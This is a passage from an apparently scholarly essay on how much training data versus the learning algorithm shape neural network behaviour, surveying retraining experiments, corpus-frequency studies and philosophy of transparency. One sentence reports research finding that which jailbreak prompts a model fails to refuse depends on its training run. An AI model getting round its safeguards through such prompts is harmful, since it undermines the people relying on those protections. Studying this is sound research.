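The term $b(x)$ is the output before training. $K$, which Domingos calls the path kernel, is the total overlap between the two inputs along the path the weights took. The coefficient $a_i$ is an average of $-L'_i$ over that path, so examples the network got badly wrong for a long time count for more.

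For the straight line, the gradients do not change during training, so the overlap between inputs $x$ and $x'$ stays at $xx' + 1$. Input 2 has an overlap of 1 with the example at 0 and 21 with the example at 10. If gradient descent starts from a flat line at zero and fits dataset A, the coefficients, with the length of training absorbed into them, are −0.1 and 0.1. The prediction is then −0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 2, which matches the fitted line. In this sum the two examples contribute −0.1 and 2.1, whereas in the sum over labels they contributed 0 and 2. Both are correct ways of writing the same prediction, so a formula of this kind does not determine how responsible each example was. Influence functions avoid the ambiguity by estimating how the prediction would change if an example had slightly more or less weight.

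Domingos concludes that a network's weights are in effect a "superposition of the training examples", which the network matches against each new input. Domingos argues that this also casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new ways of representing its data. But it does not show that the data explain nearly everything, because the measure of similarity between examples comes from the network's own gradients. That measure depends on the architecture, as Domingos acknowledges, and also on the starting weights and the path the optimiser took. Because the training data help to determine that path, one cannot treat a neural network's similarity measure as the algorithm's contribution and the labels as the data's.

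The theorem has other limits. In an ordinary kernel machine the coefficients are fixed after training, but here $a_i$ and $b$ change with the input, as Domingos acknowledges. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret. They point out that the exact kernel machine is the network's rate of change at each moment of training. They also extend the theorem to steps of realistic size, which adds an error term that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes. Their analysis covers only networks with smooth activation functions, so it excludes those with the widely used ReLU. Domingos expects the result to hold for other variants of gradient descent but leaves the proof as an open problem.

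Courtois and colleagues also tested whether the kernel helps people understand a network. It helped explain the predictions on small problems. It was less helpful on a harder problem, recovering a shape from its boundary, where the network failed on inputs too different from its training examples. Scale is also a problem for large models, because calculating the sum exactly would require the gradient for every training example throughout training, and the result would have as many terms as there were examples.

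### What the data leave open

Neither dataset in the two-point example includes the input 4.9. Dataset A is equally consistent with an output of 0, 4.9 or any other number for that input. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, formalize this observation.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorems with an example about oatmeal. Each morning for three days, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based on whether it was tasty on the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three histories, and three errors in one history. Counted this way, a rule that expects more of the same does no better than a rule that expects the opposite.

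The same holds for classifying bowls by temperature, colour and smell. If each feature has two values, there are eight kinds of bowl. After someone has tasted six of them, four labellings of the other two are still possible, and they will get half the labels wrong on average across those four, whatever they guess.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average treats every possible world as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that past examples carry no information about new ones. Wolpert gives no good reason to think we live in a world where learning is impossible. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes a similar objection. Learning provably works if we assume that the world has some structure and prefer the simplest theory that fits the examples.

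A weaker result survives the objection. Any rule that goes from data alone to predictions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. Every such rule must therefore have an inductive bias, a tendency to extend patterns in some ways and not others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms take a model as input as well as data. The model is a set of candidate hypotheses, and the person who chooses it supplies the bias. Relative to that choice, some algorithms are provably better than others, so there is good reason to pick the hypothesis that makes the fewest errors rather than the one that makes the most.

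The data determine a model's behaviour on new inputs only together with some bias, so Betker's statement that the dataset alone determines behaviour cannot be literally true. But the large neural networks Betker was comparing had all learned by some form of gradient descent and may have very similar biases. If so, differences in their data could still account for most of the differences in their behaviour. The no-free-lunch theorems do not show how similar the biases of real algorithms are, and researchers can find this out only by training models.

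### What a person needs to know

Philosophers have also asked what someone needs to know to understand a computer system. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out, and structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. In machine learning, functional transparency covers both the learning algorithm and the procedure the model has learned.

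Creel's clearest example of why the data are needed is risk scores for reoffending. If police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same offence, a score that uses earlier arrests will be biased, and nobody could discover the bias from the algorithm or the code.

In another of Creel's examples, Google researchers generated pictures that an image classifier would strongly recognise as dumbbells, and the pictures included arms. The researchers guessed that the training photographs had perhaps never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Creel counts this as run transparency because it revealed something about those photographs, but the researchers learned it by probing the trained network. As with the discovery of the source tags on horse pictures, studying the model suggested what to look for in the data.

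Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, complains that writers use "transparency" for different things, some for a property of the system and others for the situation of the people trying to understand it. Creel's account avoids some of this confusion because it is explicitly about skilled users and creators. But its category of run transparency is very broad when applied to machine learning. It covers the examples that shaped a model, the input the model is processing now, and even hardware faults. Creel invites readers to subdivide the three kinds of transparency where necessary, and run transparency needs subdividing for machine learning.

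Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, doubts that opacity is the main obstacle. Sullivan starts with Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation, in which people of two types move house if more than 70% of their neighbours are of the other type. The simulated neighbourhoods end up segregated. The rules are easy to understand, but they explain segregation in a real city only if there is evidence that people there move for this reason. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty.

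Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first identifies skin cancer from photographs, and doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. The second predicts 78 medical conditions from patients' records, but there is much weaker evidence about why the patterns hold. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because doctors screen for diabetes so routinely that having had the test carries little information. The third guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers took its success as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network was partly picking up grooming and photographic conventions. Sullivan concludes that we can learn most about the world from the first network and least from the third because of differences in the outside evidence. In a later paper, Sullivan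 describes opacity as largely the external problem of connecting a model to its target.

The asthma rule fits this view, because researchers could read it perfectly and still needed outside knowledge to interpret it. But Sullivan compares models that are roughly equally opaque, so the comparison can show that outside evidence matters but not that opacity is irrelevant. Someone who cannot tell which features a network uses may not know which outside evidence to collect. Sullivan is also asking how a model helps people understand disease or segregation, and accepts that opacity can prevent them from understanding the model itself. People need that second kind of understanding when they want to know why a chatbot gave a strange answer.

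Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan expects too much of these models as explanations. On Jensen's account, a model finds real dependencies in its data, but people don't know the causal mechanism behind them. Jensen calls this lack of knowledge mechanism uncertainty. The description fits the asthma rule, where the missing mechanism was intensive care.

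## Retraining experiments: changing one and keeping the other

Researchers can measure how much the data or the algorithm matters in a real network by changing one, keeping the other the same, retraining, and comparing the resulting models. Zech and colleagues did this when they moved pneumonia cases between the hospitals in their training set.

### Same algorithm, different data

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They gave every training photograph a random label, so a frog might be labelled a truck, and trained several networks on these labels with the same settings they used for the true ones. The random labels contained no pattern, so the networks could only memorise them. They did so almost perfectly, and training time increased only by a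 small factor. The table shows the networks' accuracy on new photographs, where guessing gives 10%.

| Network | Test accuracy after true labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 82.00% | 10.12% |
| AlexNet | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 50.51% | 10.61% |

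All five networks got more than 99% of their training photographs right under both sets of labels. A larger Inception network also learned 95.2% of the random labels for ImageNet, which has about a million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

The small Inception network scored 86% or 10% on new inputs, depending on its training data, with the same architecture, optimiser and settings. The algorithm alone therefore can't explain the good score. The usual explanations of why networks generalise had relied on the algorithm: perhaps the architecture could represent only fairly simple rules, or some setting penalised complicated ones. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network needs only $2n + d$ weights to reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples that consist of $d$ numbers each.

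*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes more narrowly that the set of rules these algorithms can learn is not simple, yet the algorithms generalise well from real data. The algorithm may still favour some of the rules that fit the data over others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this preference comes from the optimiser, since in linear models it always settles on a solution with small weights.

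Their results also allow the opposite comparison. Training the small Inception network on random labels lowers its test accuracy by 76 percentage points. Keeping the true labels and switching to the plain network with one hidden layer lowers it by 35. The size of the first drop depends on how many labels are randomised, and randomising all of them is about as drastic as a change of data can be. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, test accuracy fell steadily as that share grew, so randomising a small enough share would have lowered accuracy less than switching networks did.

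Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made a subtler change to the data. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a network now misclassifies it. Ilyas and colleagues trace these errors to patterns in the data that predict the label but that people cannot see, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as flaws in the networks.

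Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ is a function that turns an image into a number. Ilyas and colleagues call it useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after an adversary has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

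A non-robust feature meets the first condition but does not meet the second for any $\gamma$. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

To test this, researchers slightly altered a photograph of, say, a dog until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat", although it still looked like a dog. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on the result and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the old network, the new one should have learned nothing about real cats.

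When trained on randomly chosen wrong labels, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a stricter version, all the photographs in a category received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible shapes would misclassify ordinary photographs. The new network still classified 43.7% of them correctly.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept, as far as possible, only the features used by a network that resisted such alterations. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly resistant network, while ordinary training on the original photographs did not. The network they started from had learned from the original photographs, but with an objective that penalised the worst error an adversary could cause. Changing either the data or the training algorithm alone can therefore make a network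 more robust.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation does not cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for alterations that exploit the blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as good as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

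Even where the explanation holds, reading the data would not have helped predict how well the classifier would work. Someone who looked through the altered photographs would have seen wrong labels and expected a useless classifier. The same difficulty arises in subliminal learning, where a language model picks up another model's traits from text that seems unrelated to them.

### Same data, different training

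Two training runs can produce different models even when nobody deliberately changes anything, because the program draws random starting weights and shuffles the examples. A number called the random seed determines both. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their seeds. On ordinary ImageNet test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

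D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification when many different models do about equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data, and the training procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. A larger classifier pretrained on a much bigger collection did better overall, but its copies also varied far more on some corrupted photographs than on ordinary ones.

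With underspecification, a model can do just as well without the shortcut, and the seed affects how much the model relies on it. The asthma rule was different because any model that predicted the pneumonia records as well as possible had to use it. Retraining with a new seed would therefore not have removed the rule.

The clearest example involves BERT, an earlier language model from Google. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies on the same text and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. For all 100 resulting models, the correlation with people's ratings was between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these results and the actual share of women in each profession ranged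 from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. Because all the models had trained on the same text, an auditor who found the gender pattern there could have warned about it but could not have predicted how strongly any one model would follow it.

The medical results are less certain. Ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions varied in their accuracy on particular skin types, but most of that variation could have been chance. The evidence was stronger for ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, which varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the standard test pictures. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the results of a stress test apply to one checkpoint (one saved set of weights), not to an architecture or a learning algorithm.

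### The Clock and the Pizza

Models can also reach the same answers in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58, with sums wrapping back to 0 after 58, much as hours wrap around on a 12-hour clock.

Networks that use either procedure start by placing the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock each hour is worth 30°, so 8 lies at 240° and 5 at 150°. The Clock procedure adds the angles. The total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, so the answer is 1. The network stores each number as a pair of coordinates, a cosine and a sine, and combines them with the identity

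$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and a similar one for the sine, where $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. This requires the network to multiply its inputs together. It can do that with attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each token draws on the others.

The Pizza procedure takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead. For 8 and 5, this point lies inside the circle at 195°. For 10 and 3, which also add up to 1, it lies at 15°, exactly opposite. The halfway points of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same straight line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the halfway point. The areas nearest to each line look like slices of pizza.

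The halfway point has the coordinates

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The network needs to double the angle so that opposite points on a line count as the same. It can approximate this by subtracting the absolute value of one coordinate from that of the other, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Ordinary network layers compute absolute values easily, so the Pizza procedure doesn't need attention to multiply anything.

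The last step in both procedures gives every candidate answer $c$ a score, and the highest score wins:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score reflects a weakness. If two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle, such as 12 and 6 or 1 and 7, their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum, so it can't be used to distinguish one sum from another. The networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

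The networks that Zhong and colleagues classified as Clock or Pizza all reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums, so nobody could tell from the answers which procedure a network used. The scores differ, though, because a Pizza network is less confident when the two numbers being added are nearly opposite. In one network without working attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

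Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention mechanism a network could use to see what determined the procedure it learned. Networks with little attention mostly learned the Pizza procedure, and those with more learned the Clock. The change between them was sharp and occurred at a higher level of attention in wider networks. Some runs appeared to mix the two procedures. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in a circle.

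*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two procedures are nonetheless the same at a more abstract level. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and combining the groups leaves one. This is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. On this view, the task may determine the general strategy while the architecture affects how the network carries it out. Predicting where a damaged network will fail still requires knowing which procedure it uses.

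Language models show a similar split. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) finds that they solve one tracking task with either of two mechanisms. Which one a model learns depends mainly on its architecture and starting weights, and little on its size. GPT-2 models divided about evenly between the two. Pythia models, a family of open language models, tended to learn one mechanism if they had been pretrained and the other if they had not. Pretrained weights also reflect the pretraining data, so this difference is not purely an effect of the algorithm.

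### Newer experiments on language models

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence for the strong claim about data. It compares the loss, or prediction error, of more than 6,000 language model checkpoints on general text with their loss on test questions. As a model trains, these two numbers trace a curve. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, but changing the tokeniser, model size or optimiser settings hardly moved it, nor did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which uses a quite different architecture. Two models with the same data and the same training loss should therefore do about equally well on the test questions.

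This fits Betker's observation that models trained on the same dataset end up alike. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that common architectures may have very similar inductive biases. But the curve only relates one loss to another, so the architecture can still affect how far along it a model gets with a given amount of computation. The researchers also lacked the computing power to train every combination of data, tokeniser and architecture.

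In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained three architectures on the same text in the same order, with six seeds each. After the first 80 steps, the models' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, across architectures as well as seeds. Much of this agreement reflects simple facts about English, such as how common a word is, so it doesn't show that data matter more than architecture. Models trained on a different collection of text went through the same behavioral phases.

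Training runs agree less on individual answers than on average accuracy. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two unusual runs, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that which prompts a model fails to refuse depends more on the training run than on the data, while how often it fails depends strongly on the data.

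So D'Amour and colleagues' result holds in these language models, where an average can be stable while the behaviour behind it varies. The training data may explain how common a type of error is without explaining why a particular model made it on a particular prompt.

Models retrained on the same data also differ internally. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained small GPT-style models up to 50 times on the same data and looked for matching attention heads, the units that carry out attention. In one eight-layer model, heads in the first layer had near-perfect matches in other runs, but similarity fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, made the heads considerably more consistent. The running total that each layer reads and adds to varied less between runs than the heads did. *Comparing Latent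 Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) likewise concludes that the two architectures move information differently but represent similar features, and it attributes the similarity to the training data.

A random seed usually sets both a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the two separately for a 300-million-parameter model. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Either source of randomness alone seems enough to produce most of the variation, though each estimate rests on only five runs.

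Sometimes the seed determines whether training succeeds. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs that used the same ordinary recipe and differed only in starting weights and data order. Three of them failed to converge.

### What retraining can establish, and at what scale

If two sets of runs differ in only one respect, and the gap between them is larger than the gaps between repeats, then that change caused the difference. This is stronger evidence than the case reports without retraining offer. But the size of the effect applies only to the particular change, models and test, because data and algorithm interact. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that differences between carefully tuned architectures can almost disappear in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, while better data make them easier to see. A team that compared architectures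 using weak data could conclude that architecture hardly matters.

Repeats are essential because a difference found in a single comparison could be due only to chance. An earlier part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), found that benchmark scores at that scale varied greatly between seeds, even with the data order fixed.

Repeated training soon becomes too expensive as models grow. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of the cost. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) mostly reports single runs, since its experiments with three-billion-weight models alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens. Only its most important comparison was repeated, with three seeds, and the main effect remained. Even one extra run would be a major expense for the far larger commercial models.

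It is unclear how far results from smaller models apply to larger ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained with different seeds first grow more alike, then less alike, and then slowly more alike again. Larger models grew alike again faster, while the smallest never did. The largest models may therefore depend less on their seeds than the small ones that researchers can afford to retrain. But in the models they tested, agreement was weaker for rare words than for common ones.

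## Corpus counts: how often something appears and how well the model does

Counting takes less computation than retraining. A researcher counts how often different facts, numbers or phrasings occur in the training text, tests a trained model on each one, and checks whether accuracy rises with the count. The result is only a correlation, and frequent things differ from rare ones in other ways. They are often simpler, people have written about them in more detail, and tests include more questions about them.

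### Numbers and rare facts

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted every whole number of up to six digits in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of English text. They then gave arithmetic questions to GPT-J and two smaller models that had trained on it. Their measure was the gap in accuracy between the most and least frequent tenth of the numbers:

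$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{top } 10\%) - \text{Acc}(\text{bottom } 10\%)$$

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right, with a gap of 77.6 percentage points. It got 88.2% of additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in the Pile, GPT-J's training data.

Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easy to multiply, which could produce much of the gap. That can't explain all of it, since GPT-J did more than 20 points better when multiplying by 24 than by 23. The gap vanished when GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, but the model got 99.6% right after eight examples, and accuracy that high leaves almost no room for a gap.

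Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did the same for facts. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a program counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, the largest model they tested (176 billion weights), rose from 25% on questions with about ten such documents to above 55% on questions with about 10,000.

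Mentions of Dante alone or Florence alone also correlate with accuracy, but not among questions where the two names occur together fewer than five times. The joint count is also a rough measure. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant.

Questions about rare facts might be harder in themselves. To check this, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people had answered one of the question sets, and found that they did best on the questions with the fewest documents. But the people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. Their results therefore show that the questions about rare facts were not harder to understand, but give little evidence about whether the facts were harder to remember.

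The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a public collection of web text. Then they picked 100 questions from each range of counts, deleted every document that mentioned both names, and trained again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many such documents but hardly changed on those that had had few, most of which the first model had also got wrong.

This is good evidence that the documents mattered, but the deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. A comparison with questions whose documents stayed in would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training. The experiment also compares only all of a question's documents with none of them, so it doesn't show that accuracy would follow the number of documents between those extremes.

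### The cipher example

A better way to separate frequency from difficulty is to find two tasks that are equally hard but not equally common. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "dog" into "eph". Decoding moves each letter back by the same number of places, so anyone who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can also undo a shift of 2.

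In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode 100 sentences at each of the 25 possible shifts. Every prompt gave the size of the shift and an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly at a shift of 1, 2% at a shift of 2, 76% at a shift of 3, about half at a shift of 13, and less than 3% at every other shift.

The shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the three most common in C4. Explanations of ciphers often start with a shift of 1, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 did far better at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 2, even though larger shifts need more counting, so difficulty can't explain the results.

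Its wrong answers were often fluent. One sentence read "Well, if they don't come, so be it", and GPT-4 decoded it from a shift of 2 as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\, P(\text{output})$$

Only one sentence fits a given cipher text, so the first factor on the right should determine the answer. But if a model has learned the cipher poorly, several sentences will seem possible, and the second factor then makes the model more likely to choose the most ordinary one. At a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy was 51% when the answer was a normal sentence from a news site, and 13% when the researchers had swapped in unlikely words and shuffled them.

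The same study includes other matched pairs:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 accuracy | Rarer version | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a word from a list of words | Use first letters | 76% | Use second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
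| Sort numbers | Descending order | 80% | Ascending order | 82% |

The last two rows are the most informative. Alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but descending order appears only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. The accuracy gap between the two orders is large for words and absent for numbers, as expected if frequency were responsible.

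The counts predict finer differences less well. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have a different mix of documents from C4's. They could not check because OpenAI has not released that text. Common tasks may also have appeared more often in GPT-4's fine-tuning data, which a count of web pages would not include.

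### Newer studies on open models

Much of the newer work uses OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes the training text and intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can count how often something had appeared by any point in a model's training.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked whether frequency also affects how a model stores facts. Take the relation between musicians and their instruments. If $s$ is the model's internal representation of a musician and $o$ its representation of the instrument, one simple formula may work for nearly all musicians:

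$$o \approx W s + b$$

Where it does, researchers can use the formula to edit the representation of Miles Davis so that the model answers "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Across relations, the success rate of such edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the two names occurred together in the training text, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 for the counts of each name individually. Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once the pairs in a relation had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Whether the pairs appeared early or late in training made no difference.

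A model can do well without reaching such a threshold. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of open models and tools for studying how models acquire facts, reports exceptions in which models forgot facts that had recently appeared more than 1,000 times or learned facts that had appeared ten times or fewer.

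Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied how models learn to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each checkpoint they tested whether the model's choice was best predicted by how often the training text mentioned each country, the order of the countries in the question, or their actual sizes. Small models went through three phases, choosing first the country mentioned more often in the training text, then the one in a particular position in the question, and finally the correct one.

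When the researchers then changed the training data, models that saw few or no solved comparisons never got past the second phase. Evening out how often countries appeared made the first phase much weaker, and the correct method emerged sooner. So in these small models the frequencies caused the early habit, although evening out the mentions also changes the topics, since it means dropping articles about American politics and adding ones about, for example, fruit in Madagascar.

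The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion weights. Large countries are mentioned more often, so a model that picks the more familiar name might appear to have learned about area. To control for this, Chan and colleagues also asked which item was *smaller*, where the more familiar name is usually wrong. At the earliest checkpoint of the largest model, frequency was still the best predictor in eight of these nine tasks.

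The versions with 1 and 7 billion weights never learned to compare areas correctly, while those with 13 and 32 billion did. All four trained on text from the same collection, so counting how often it mentions each country could not have shown which models would succeed.

Model size and frequency also work together in Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how accurate the references were. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted

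$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

where $P$ is the number of weights, $S$ the number of scholarly works on the topic and $\sigma$ a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The two quantities explained 60% of the variance. But $S$ comes from a public catalogue, not from anyone's training data, and it measures more than exposure. Some topics had millions of works and others fewer than 50, so on the broad topics a model also had far more correct answers to choose from.

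An experiment in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems. The researchers scored documents by how closely their word frequencies matched those of seven tests, kept different shares of the best-matching ones, and trained a new model on the same amount of text each time. For one large web collection, accuracy on the seven tests rose each time the selection became stricter, while average accuracy on four other tests showed no trend. The choice of data therefore changed what the models were good at. The shared words may not be the reason, though, because documents that share a test's vocabulary probably also share its subject matter.

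### Reasoning models

GPT-4 answered the cipher questions directly. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, and these models' performance depends much less on how common a task is. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 made words from second letters with 99.9% accuracy and from first letters with 100%, and did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the other tasks.

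o1's advantage on common versions of a task came back when the tasks were harder. When every word in a list began with "i", it was clearly better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also decoded unlikely sentences better when the cipher shifted letters by 13 places than by 12. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It generated far more hidden reasoning for rare ciphers and for forming words from second letters, even where its accuracy was the same as on the common versions.

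That version of o1 dates from September 2024. Current models are much stronger, and simple ciphers are probably now too easy to reveal any effect in the best of them. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) still found room for improvement on shift ciphers in weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini at its low setting.

The effect has lasted longer for facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it, and as known if it could also answer differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, and rare facts were only a few points behind popular ones. But without reasoning first, they could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of the facts, and here the gap between popular and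 rare facts often exceeded 25 points.

Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, and it helped most with rare ones. Kandpal and colleagues had estimated that a model might need a quadrillion weights to do well on rare facts, on the assumption that smaller models had failed to learn them. But the smaller models may have learned many of those facts and failed to recall them. Wikipedia is a favourable case, however, because developers are especially likely to include it in training. Facts that appear only on obscure web pages may be missing altogether.

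### Tracing exact wording

Counts describe many questions at once. To study a single answer, one can search the training text for its wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo models, searching 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds.

The speed comes from sorting the text in advance. Suppose the whole training text were "the cat sat on the mat". The tool would take the text from each word to the end and put the results in alphabetical order:

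- cat sat on the mat
- mat
- on the mat
- sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat
- the mat

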